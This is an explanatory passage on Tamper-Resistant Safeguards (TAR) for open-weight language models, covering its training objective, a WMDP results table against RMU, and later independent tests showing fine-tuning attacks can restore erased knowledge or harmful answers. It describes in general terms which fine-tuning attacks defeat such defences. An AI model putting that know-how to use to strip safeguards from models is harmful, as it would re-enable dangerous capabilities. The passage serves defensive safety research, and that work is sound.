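Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) works on a finished model and deals with relearning directly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed it for models whose weights anyone can download. It begins with an ordinary erasure, then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to bring the knowledge back. The objective is

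$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where attack(θ) is the model after the simulated fine-tuning and the two λs are weights. The first loss is low if the attacked model still fails on the forget set. The second preserves the model's predictions and activations on retain text.

Calculating exactly how a change to the original parameters would affect the outcome of a long attack takes too much computation. TAR therefore computes the slope of the first loss at the attacked parameters and uses it to update the original ones. Suppose the attack moves a parameter from 0.80 to 0.70, where the slope is −0.5. If we ignore the retain term and use a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight of 1, TAR raises the original parameter from 0.80 to 0.85, and the next simulated attack starts from 0.85.

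The choice of the first loss was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for raising the attacker's prediction loss, that loss rose sharply in the first few attack steps and then quickly fell back. Rewarding high entropy on the forget set, as in MaxEnt, eventually blocked the attack from start to finish.

They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for 750 rounds against attacks of 64 steps. Running one full attack per round would take 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, but they used a shortcut to reduce the computation. They then tested the model against up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy in per cent on each part of WMDP, with the average over all attacks in the last column. "Other subjects" is accuracy on MMLU without the questions related to the erased subject.

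| Erased subject | Method | Other subjects | Before attacks | After attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
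| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR kept the average close to chance, while RMU lost nearly all its effect. But TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects by 10.6 points on average, a far larger drop than RMU's. The averages also overstate TAR's robustness, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning through small adapters and against some learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks. They showed that training against a known weakness could fix it, but a developer can't anticipate every attack.

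Lee and colleagues later pointed out that a few of the attacks in TAR's own evaluation fully recovered the lost performance. In their own experiments, they couldn't find settings for TAR that kept reasonable performance on the retain set, though they spent only limited time searching.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest independent test. The researchers attacked 21 downloadable models in nine ways, trying 40 configurations of each attack on each model. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with added defences, including TAR, using weights released by the defences' inventors. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general exam. The most harmful attack on each model scored above 0.74.

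That test measured whether models still refused harmful requests, so it doesn't show how much erased biology an attacker could recover from a TAR model. It does suggest that a defence can look strong until someone other than its developers tries to break it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.
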